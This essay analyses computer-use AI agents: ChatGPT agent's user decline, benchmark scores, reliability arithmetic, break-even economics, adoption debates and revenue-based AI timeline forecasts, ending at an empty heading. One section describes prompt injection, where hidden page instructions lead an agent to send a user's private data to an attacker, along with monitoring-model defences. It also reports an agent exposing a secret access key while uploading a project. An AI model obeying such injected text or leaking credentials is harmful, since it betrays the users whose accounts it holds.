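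A launch peak always includes people who are just curious, as Sora's did, so some decline was inevitable. But OpenAI was still widening access to ChatGPT agent during those weeks, adding its Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The limit of 40 messages a month doesn't explain the fall well either, since it allowed a task or two every week.

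Around the same time, OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. The forecast covered agents in general, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the cut was due to this agent.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published three scores for the model behind Operator. Two were on web tests, where the previous best results came from agents built only for browsing.

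| Test | What it asks | Previous best | Operator's model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Tasks on a full desktop, using ordinary programs and files | 22.0% | 38.1% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Tasks on offline imitations of shops, forums and site-management tools | 57.1% | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Mostly simple tasks on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps | 87.0% | 87.0% | not given |

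Operator was good at simple web tasks, but it failed at more than 60% of desktop tasks. ChatGPT agent did better on WebArena. It scored 45.5% on a test of editing real spreadsheets, compared with 71.3% for people.

By June 2026 the best models had passed the human score on OSWorld. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that AI has mastered using a computer.

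But the typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these with 108 longer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amounts in messy receipts, matching them to emails and bank records, and looking up employee details in an old report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should claim. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs, although it scored 54.8% when graders gave partial credit.

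Scores have risen since then. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's best computer use model" (Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6，“强拆”App的墙*. These are more likely to be partial-credit scores than full-completion rates, since GPT-5.5 had earned 49.5% with partial credit in June but fully completed only 13.0% of tasks. Comparing them with the 20.6% would probably exaggerate the progress a great deal.

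Speed has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person needs about 96 minutes.

The strongest models of November 2026 still fall short of a good employee on some work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

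### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, then

chance of success = pⁿ

At 95% per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99%, it finishes 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
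| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

The formula can also be used to calculate success per step from success per task. An OSWorld task takes about 30 steps, so Operator's 38.1% corresponds to 96.8% success per step, and the 83.5% that XLANG Lab gives for Opus 4.8 corresponds to 99.4%. The error rate per step fell by roughly four-fifths in about 17 months, from 3.2% to 0.6%.

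On the longer test, OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps per task when it took one action at a time. If each step had succeeded 99.4% of the time, it would have completed 32% of the tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The greater number of steps therefore accounts for most of the drop from 83.5% to 18.5%, though the steps in long tasks also seem to be harder.

XLANG Lab's analysis suggests that the agents were generally competent at clicking and writing code, but failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. It scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra made two-thirds fewer clicking errors, yet its OSWorld 2.0 score was only seven points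 higher.

Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If an agent with 95% success per step notices and fixes half its errors, its effective rate is 97.5%, and its success on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 60%. But the agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

An agent can also succeed more often by taking fewer steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, replacing 20 clicks with five commands raises the chance of completing the task from 36% to 77%. GPT-5.5 already worked mostly this way on OSWorld 2.0, with 78% of its effort going to code, APIs and files. Part of the recent progress in "computer use" may therefore come from agents relying less on the screen.

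### When an agent is worth using

A user compares the time an agent saves with the time it takes up. Suppose that a successful task saves ten minutes, supervising the agent costs four minutes whether or not it succeeds, and a failure costs six more minutes to clean up. With success rate s, the average gain in minutes is

10s − 4 − 6(1 − s) = 16s − 10

This is positive only if s is above 10/16, or 62.5%. Below that, the user is better off doing the task themselves, even if the agent is free.

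Here is what happens to the user of a 20-step agent as it improves:

| Success per step | Success per task | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −4.3 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | −1.3 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | 0.7 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 3.1 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 5.7 minutes |

Going from 95% to 97% removes two-fifths of the errors, which is a real technical achievement, but it should earn the company nothing because the user still loses time. Going from 97% to 99% makes the agent worth having. Steady technical gains can therefore bring in no money for a while and then a lot.

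The change can be sharper if users stop watching an agent once they trust it. At 99% reliability per step, cutting supervision from four minutes to one would raise the gain from 3.1 minutes to 6.1. But users and tasks differ, so people would cross the threshold at different times and sales would rise more smoothly than the table suggests.

The break-even point depends heavily on the task. If success saves b minutes, supervision costs c and a failure costs f more, it is

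(c + f) ÷ (b + f)

For a task that takes a person two minutes, b is at most two. With the same costs as before, the break-even rate is 10 ÷ 8, or 125%, which no agent can reach. This makes an agent that does well on OSWorld hard to sell, because tasks that short are hardly worth delegating.

A 1.6-hour job is much more worth delegating. If supervision takes ten minutes and a failure wastes another 20, delegating saves time overall as long as the agent succeeds on at least 26% of attempts. (The ten and 20 minutes are invented, and the required success rate would be lower if the user could complete a half-finished job.) In June 2026 the best agent was getting close, at 20.6%. But its success rate was much lower on the longest jobs, which have the most time to save. In XLANG Lab's comparison by task length, no model completed any job that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

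Customers who pay by the token also have to consider cost. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of tokens per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, so each completed job cost around $350. GPT-5.5 was less accurate but much cheaper, at about $25.50 per attempt and just under $200 per completed job. A person earning $60 an hour would do the typical job for $96. Prices have since fallen. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic estimates cheaper cached input in Fable 5.1 can cut the cost of agent work by up to 45%.

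### Why averages hide the good uses

An agent with a poor average can still be very useful for particular tasks. OpenAI published results for Operator on eight sample requests, with ten attempts at each:

| Request | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Find and summarise pages about bears | 10 |
| Make a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Build a playlist of 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a shop's deal on a particular drink | 9 |
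| Find a concert hall, with detailed hints | 8 |
| Format text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |
| Find a concert hall, without the hints | 3 |
| Find a house matching several requirements | 3 |

Operator succeeded in 57 of the 80 attempts, or 71%. With the times in the first example, a user who gave it all eight requests would save an average of about 1.4 minutes per request. Someone who knew to use it only for the first five would save five minutes per request, while someone who happened to choose the last three would lose almost five.

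New users couldn't tell in advance which group their task belonged to. Even for the same concert hall, the success rate depended on whether they specified the exact hours and told Operator to look in the site's filters. They could learn this only by trial and error, and each failure took ten minutes, so it would be reasonable to give up after two or three.

OpenAI chose these few examples to illustrate Operator's strengths and weaknesses, so the 71% isn't a fair estimate of its overall success rate. A person could also handle several of the easy requests in a few minutes, and would hardly pay $200 a month to avoid them.

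### Security as a cost of supervision

An agent that reads web pages may encounter a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or message and hopes the model will treat them as coming from the user. A chatbot that falls for this might give a wrong answer, but an agent logged in to someone's accounts could send their private data to the attacker.

OpenAI trained its agents to ignore such instructions and used a second model to pause the agent if something looked suspicious. In an early internal test, Operator's model recognised all but one of the attempts. OpenAI also required confirmations and active supervision for certain actions, had the agents refuse bank transfers, and advised ChatGPT agent's users to disconnect accounts that a task didn't need.

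Most of these precautions make the agent less useful. Because it asks for confirmations, the user can't leave it alone for half an hour, which makes its slowness a real problem rather than a small inconvenience. It also refuses some of the tasks that people might most like to hand over.

Rare disasters can also cancel most of the time an agent saves. If one task in 1,000 led to a stolen account or a similar problem that took 50 hours to sort out, the average loss would be three minutes per task, nearly all of the 3.1-minute gain at 99% success per step. These odds are invented, and nobody has published real ones for ChatGPT agent. A cautious user who can't estimate the risk has good reason to keep watching, even if the agent rarely fails at ordinary work.

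Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project successfully but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. A user who only checked that the upload had worked would have missed the exposed key.

### Did poor reliability cause the fall?

The Information's source instead said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know the agent existed, and that speed, reliability and security issues worsened the problem. It also criticises the name, because ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code without "agent mode".

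At the agent's peak, 31 million of the 35 million paying users didn't use it in a given week. Most of them had probably never tried it, so its failures can't have put them off directly. They more likely didn't know about it or didn't see what it was for. But at least three million people used it and then stopped. They knew it existed and had thought of something to try, so they more plausibly stopped because it was unreliable or slow, or because they had only been curious.

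The two explanations are connected. OpenAI could have advertised the agent much more clearly if it had worked on nearly everything, or if the tasks it was good at had formed an obvious group. The company has since moved towards specialised agents, such as a shopping assistant, which The Decoder says are easier to understand and more reliable. If those do well, it will be hard to tell whether the clearer purpose or the better reliability was responsible.

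Some users probably also switched to deep research, another tool within ChatGPT. It could answer many of the questions that people had sent to Operator, and they didn't have to watch a cursor move. Nobody has published how many of the agent's former users switched to it.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have concluded that people had no use for computer-use agents. It made computer use central to the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In October it announced in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) that its next goal was specialised business software, starting with contracts. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which can also act on a user's behalf, had meanwhile attracted many more users than ChatGPT agent ever did.

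The main difficulty for forecasters is that low use doesn't show how far an agent's success rate is below break-even. Agents that succeed 20% and 60% of the time both waste the user's time, so both will lose their users. ChatGPT agent's decline suggests that it was below break-even for most of the tasks people tried. Test scores are a better guide to how far below, provided the test tasks are as long as the ones people want done.

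## Telling missing capability from slow adoption

An agent that fails half its tasks lacks something its users need. But a system that works well can also sell poorly at first because people and firms take time to adopt it. Revenue held back by missing capability can't arrive until AI companies improve their models, whereas revenue held back by slow adoption should arrive eventually even if the models stay the same. The growth of coding agents since late 2025 suggests that better models started the boom and that gradual adoption then kept it going for months.

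### What each explanation predicts

If a release sold poorly because the model lacked capability, use should jump when a better model arrives, even if customers and their organisations haven't changed. If it sold poorly because customers were slow to adopt it, use should climb gradually while the model stays the same. The model may also have been good enough but sold in a product whose purpose was unclear, in which case use should rise when the same model appears in a better product.

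| What happens | Capability was missing | Adoption was slow | The product was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives in the same product | Use jumps | Use keeps climbing as before | Little change |
| Nothing changes for months | Use stays low | Use climbs gradually | Use stays low |
| The same model arrives in a clearer product | Little change | Use keeps climbing as before | Use jumps |
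| People try it on work they need done | Most give up | Most stay | Those who find a good use stay |

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for ChatGPT agent's weak uptake. The product lost most of its users within months, whereas a useful product that spreads slowly should start with few users and gain more.

Anthropic's Claude Code shows how much the product can matter. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website pointed out that Claude models were much less useful for programming through an ordinary chat window than through Claude Code. Someone who had seen only the chat window might have concluded that the models couldn't program well. People could make the same mistake about other kinds of work for which nobody has yet built a good product.

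These predictions are hard to test because companies often change the model, the product and the price in the same week. A chip shortage can also look like slow adoption, because sales rise gradually if a company admits new customers only as fast as it can serve them.

### Patel's case against blaming diffusion

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people blame slow adoption far too readily. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called this explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. His argument has five steps:

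1. Firms hire people all the time, even though it is a gamble. Good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive.
2. An AI as able as a human worker would be easier to take on. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. A firm that liked one copy could simply run more.
3. Such an AI would therefore spread at least as fast as firms hire people. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so customers would spend trillions on tokens.
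4. AI companies' revenue is nowhere near that.
5. So today's models are much less able than human workers.

Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other such small tasks. A human employee learns each one from a few corrections, without anyone having to build a training programme for it.

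Patel also quotes a version of the argument from AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's general abilities, could do whatever they do. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to work out how to use them, whereas an immigrant looks for work, asks questions and adapts to the employer.

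The comparison with immigrants is useful, but it makes adoption sound too easy. A foreign doctor, however skilled, may need a new licence before treating anyone. An AI system would face similar barriers, and it can't be sued or sent to prison if something goes wrong. A firm that runs 1,000 copies of a model also has to worry that they all share a weakness. These barriers could delay adoption by months or years, but it is harder to see why they would delay it by decades if the AI were as capable as a good employee.

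Patel exaggerated the revenue gap in step 4 when he put it at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their pay was about 1,000 times the two companies' run rate at the time, and about 230 times by the end of November 2026. Even the smaller gap is big enough for his argument to work.

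A bigger problem is that the conclusion is too weak to explain why a particular product sold poorly. Hardly anyone claimed that GPT-4.5 or Operator could replace an employee. A tool can be far less capable than a person and still be worth buying, and such a tool could spread slowly for the usual reasons. So the argument refutes the claim that AGI is already here and firms haven't noticed, but it can't settle whether a more modest product sold poorly because it wasn't good enough or because adoption takes time.

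### Amodei's reply

Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AI hadn't reached human level, but insisted that diffusion was real. He described two fast exponentials, one for the models' capability and a later one for their spread through the economy.

His main evidence was Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, yet individual programmers and start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. A large company has to get legal approval and pass security checks. Its leaders have to decide the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and then someone has to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

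This is a good comparison because large companies and start-ups can buy the same model in the same product at the same time, so a difference in capability can't easily explain the delay. However, a large company's old, complicated software may be harder for an agent to work on than a start-up's. Amodei also sells the product, so he would prefer to attribute the delay to customers' paperwork. But the delay he describes is months, and he said that even cautious firms were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

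Amodei thinks diffusion matters a great deal, but he said limited skill was one of the things blocking the deployment of agents that use a computer's screen and mouse. This is the case most relevant to Operator and ChatGPT agent. He said computer use had to "pass a point of reliability".

### The case that organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much longer delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages they describe: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms begin to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of them. The early stages depend on the later ones too, because developers learn what to fix by watching people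 use the products.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives safety as one of the main reasons to expect delay. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After failures like that, a hospital would be right to test the next tool slowly. Another reason for delay is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a model can't learn it in advance.

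Narayanan and Kapoor also think that counts of users exaggerate how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It is unfair to compare that 40% with the 20% of adults that personal computers had reached after three years, because a computer cost a lot of money and a chatbot account can be free.

Their view is closer to Patel's than it first appears. The sepsis tool failed because it didn't work well enough, a capability problem that hospitals discovered only by using it. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* stresses that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Patel likewise complains that models become impressive much faster than they become useful.

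If an AI could learn a job as a person does, Patel expects that firms would rush to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect that organisations would keep people in charge and extend the AI's responsibilities slowly, because an unreliable system with too much freedom is bad for business. Nobody has built an AI that would test these predictions directly.

Evidence from programming suggests faster adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But programming is close to the best case for quick adoption, since a developer can run the code, see whether it works and undo a mistake. The adoption of coding agents is much weaker evidence about hospitals, where mistakes can kill people. Competition could still speed up adoption elsewhere, if firms that adopt AI early take customers from those that wait.

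### Why Patel changed his mind about timelines

In November 2026 Patel said he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away.

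Patel's first reason was mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million reward. He argues that AI research is similar in that its results can be checked, since researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. AI could therefore make progress by trying a huge number of ideas and keeping the ones that work.

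He also cites measurements from inside Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months there and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. By Anthropic's own count, the share of this work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to over 26% six months later.

None of these reasons is about sales or adoption. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still attributes AI's low earnings compared with human workers to the models' poor ability to learn, which makes them less productive. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor."

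Patel has changed his view of how AI companies could overcome that weakness. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build an AI that had it. He now expects AI that is good at a narrow range of research tasks to speed up progress on everything else. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure worth optimising is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has several good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

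Patel holds both that AI is missing important capabilities and that timelines are short. If he is right, an office agent could sell badly because it can't do the work, even while the same company's models are rapidly automating its research. Poor sales would then correctly indicate that AI can't yet do most office jobs, but would give little evidence of how soon it could.

### Claude Code after Opus 4.5

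The closest thing to a clean test came in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers could already use Claude Code with earlier models, so the model improved while the product was already available. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) calls the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code a key moment for AI-assisted programming. He quotes Willison's explanation that a modest improvement carried the models across "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder problems.

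Use did rise quickly afterwards. By February 2026, Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since January and its revenue run rate was $2.5 billion, according to gu-log (2026). That source is a personal blog, which is weak evidence, but the figures are believable because Anthropic's total run rate rose from about $9 billion to $14 billion over roughly the same weeks. Claude Code would have supplied about 18% of the new total.

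Opus 4.5 was only part of the reason. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the new models. That is an adoption effect, because the break didn't make Claude more capable. A doubling that began more than a month after the release also looks more like people hearing about a useful tool than an instant response to it.

Later data suggest that people also learned to use agents for more valuable work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, from what similar freelance jobs paid, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Either better models or more experienced users could explain the increase. Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, far more than the occasional use that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2024. But these people chose a programming agent, so their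 average may not be typical of everyone with access to one.

Heavy use doesn't prove that an agent saves time, either. In his interview with Amodei, Patel brought up a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. The study predates Opus 4.5. Amodei estimated that in February 2026 coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he is right, the benefit went from barely noticeable to clearly worthwhile in the same period that use grew rapidly.

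Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable user count for Cowork, its agent for office work. The company's sales figures may also understate demand. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, who expected a compute shortage to hold back Anthropic's growth.

### What drove Codex to 10 million users

Use of OpenAI's agents grew about as dramatically, and OpenAI published many more user counts. Codex, its programming agent, had about 2 million weekly users in March 2026. By 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million. The table separates the changes OpenAI made during that period. The weekly growth rates are rough estimates calculated from the user counts.

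| Period in 2026 | Weekly users (millions) | Growth per week | New model | New product or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February to 4 March | under 0.9 to 1.6 | about 17% | GPT-5.3-Codex | Desktop app |
| 4 March to 8 April | 1.6 to 3 | 13% | | Windows app |
| 8 to 21 April | 3 to 4 | 17% | | |
| 21 April to 31 May | 4 to 5 | 4% | GPT-5.5 | Partnership with Amazon's cloud business |
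| 31 May to 12 July | 5 to 6 | 3% | GPT-5.6, on 9 July | ChatGPT Work and a merged desktop app, on 9 July |
| 12 to 21 July | 6 to 10, including ChatGPT Work | 49% | | ChatGPT Work reaches more plans |

The first jump could have come from either the model or the app. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than a million people downloaded the desktop app in about a month, but GPT-5.3-Codex came out at almost the same time. The app also let people manage several agents at once (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI at One Year*), so they may have wanted it for reasons unrelated to the new model.

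The April data are more informative. According to *Codex at Four Million* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex reached 4 million users two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so that model can't have caused the increase. After the release, weekly growth slowed from 17% to 4%. This is roughly what we would expect if people were still discovering a tool that was already good enough, and a better model made little immediate difference. Smaller model updates may also have contributed to the growth.

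OpenAI was also giving users more for their money in April. When Codex reached 3 million users, OpenAI reset everyone's usage limits and changed its pricing (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI 3 Million Users*). Altman promised another reset at every further million up to 10 million (Business Today, 2026). A reset gives people who have run out of usage a reason to come back that week, which is likely to raise the user count that OpenAI is celebrating.

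On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and moved Codex into a redesigned ChatGPT desktop app. Use of the agents rose about 2.5 times in the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Because these changes came together, it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from greater capability. The new app put Codex in front of people who had opened ChatGPT for something else, and ChatGPT Work brought in users whom the March figure couldn't have included. Codex alone had roughly 8 million users by the middle of July, so about 2 million of the 10 million came from ChatGPT Work.

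ChatGPT Work's growth doesn't show whether ChatGPT agent suffered mainly from an unclear purpose. Both products can operate a computer, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work for recognisable jobs such as making spreadsheets, slides and reports. But ChatGPT Work also runs on a model a year newer, which could explain its growth instead.

In early June, before ChatGPT Work existed, about 20% of Codex's 5 million users were knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). So about a million people were using Codex for office work, although it was named and originally built for programming. Its unclear purpose evidently didn't stop them once it was useful enough, though a clearer product might have attracted far more people.

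Codex use also grew quickly inside companies, rising sixfold on ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans between January and late April. Total Codex users grew at least 4.6-fold between early February and late April, so organisations don't seem to have lagged far behind individuals. But a few eager firms could account for the growth inside companies, so the large companies Amodei described may still have been waiting for approval.

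### How far to trust the user counts

Weekly active user counts for Codex treat someone who opened it once the same as someone who ran it all day, and they don't separate paying customers from free ones. Panto, a software company, reports that OpenAI's free plan included Codex by April. The counts also don't show how many people came back after the first few weeks, and ChatGPT agent failed to retain users past that point.

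The dates are imprecise too. One of Vaughan's articles implies that Codex went from 2 million to 3 million users in about a week, but the head of Codex said it took a little under a month. The longer period is more likely, because the one-week estimate starts from a report of "2M+" users, which could mean well over 2 million.

OpenAI chooses which numbers to publish and when. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) argues that the June report was meant to win attention back from Anthropic, especially from Cowork, as both companies prepared to go public. The largest growth figures also start from very small numbers. OpenAI reports that the number of individual non-developer users grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. If there were about a million of them by June, there were only about 7,300 the previous August.

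Even with these problems, the overall growth is hard to dismiss. Codex gained users for months after its relaunch, and Anthropic's revenue, which is much harder to inflate with free users, rose over the same period.

### Stacked S-curves

Writing for Epoch AI, You and Bye offer a way to combine the two explanations. When a useful technology spreads, the number of users typically follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off when most potential users have it. They suggest that AI's growth may consist of several of these curves stacked on top of each other, each starting when models cross a capability threshold that makes a new kind of work possible.

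A standard formula for one curve is

users after t months = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the eventual number of users, r sets the speed of growth and m is the month in which use reaches half of K. Suppose that a coding agent will eventually have 50 million users, that r is 0.5 and that it gets halfway in month 12. Suppose also that a later model makes office agents useful, and that they will eventually have 200 million users and get halfway in month 30. (All these numbers are invented.)

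| Month | Coding agent (millions) | Office agent (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | almost none | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | almost none | 2.4 |
| 12 | 25 | almost none | 25 |
| 18 | 47.6 | 0.5 | 48.1 |
| 24 | 49.9 | 9.5 | 59.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

After three months, the coding agent's user base is growing by more than 60% a month. That growth rate would be a better guide than the total of only half a million users, which someone could easily mistake for failure. The total is also misleading later. It grows by less than a quarter between months 18 and 24, as if the market were nearly full, then grows 2.5-fold in the next six months.

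AI revenue has had one growth spurt of this kind. OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product for developers. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may have started a second spurt when they crossed a capability threshold around Opus 4.5. The next could come when agents can take on large projects or automate office work outside programming.

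The ChatGPT example also shows that a threshold can depend on the product as well as the model. The original ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was better than GPT-3, but OpenAI had also given people a simple chat window instead of a developer API. A clearer product can start a new adoption curve, at least when the model is nearly good enough.

A release that sells poorly at first may just need time if few people have tried it but most of them have kept using it. If many people try it and leave, as they did with ChatGPT agent, more time won't help much, but a moderately better model might help a lot.

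The picture's flexibility is also its main weakness. With enough curves, a forecaster can fit almost any history of growth after the fact and call every slowdown a pause before the next threshold. You and Bye don't claim to know how many thresholds remain, or whether each one will start a new curve. To make the idea testable, a forecaster would have to name a threshold in advance, such as completing most two-hour office jobs without help, and predict that paid use will grow faster within a few months of a model reaching it.

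## How revenue is used to forecast transformative AI

Some forecasters extrapolate total AI revenue to the level they would expect transformative AI to earn. Their dates have ranged from the end of 2026 to about 2045, mostly because they differ on how long revenue can keep growing at its recent pace. A single failed product hardly affects these forecasts, especially while chips are scarce, because the company can use the product's chips for something that sells.

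### The calculation

The forecaster first chooses a level of AI, such as AI that can do all remote work, and estimates how much revenue it would bring in. They then choose a growth rate and calculate

years to target = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion at the end of November 2026. It would have to grow about 153-fold to reach $20 trillion. If it tripled every year, that would take log(153) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.6 years, until the middle of 2031.

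| Yearly growth | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 5-fold | 1.7 | 3.1 |

A tenfold error in the revenue target shifts the forecast date by 3.3 years if revenue doubles every year, but by only 1.4 years if it grows fivefold every year. Forecasters who expect faster growth therefore need a less precise target.

If growth doesn't slow, AI revenue would reach even a target as high as the whole world economy in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from about $20 billion in revenue, assumed 4.1-fold yearly growth and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. You and Bye calculated in August 2026 that AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it tripled every year. They called this calculation very naive, and the AI Futures Project gave its version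 only some weight, because revenue trends change all the time.

### Erdil's 20-year median

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) tried to forecast when AI would be able to do all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay, and 46% of that pay, or about $7.4 trillion a year, goes to jobs that people can do from home. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

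He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. If that revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its growth had been nearly linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

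Erdil thought the straight line was far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median forecast for full automation was about 20 years, and he gave it around a 30% chance of happening within ten. His main precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

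The date depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and it takes 7.6 doublings to get from there to $20 trillion. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate falls by a fixed percentage with each one:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

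Erdil wrote that any slowdown would support multi-decade timelines, but a 10% slowdown adds only about three and a half years. The 30% slowdown he chose gives 33 years from this rough starting point, so his median of 20 years must also depend on other assumptions.

One of these is about hardware. Erdil expects AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This argument relies on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power and on AI being no more efficient than a brain, but not on revenue trends.

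OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster again up to August 2026, whereas Erdil's argument would suggest that AI companies' revenue growth would slow. This doesn't directly test his forecast, which was about Nvidia. Companies buy Nvidia's chips for research and to serve customers they hope to win, so its sales partly reflect what AI companies expect to earn later.

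### Larsen's two-year window

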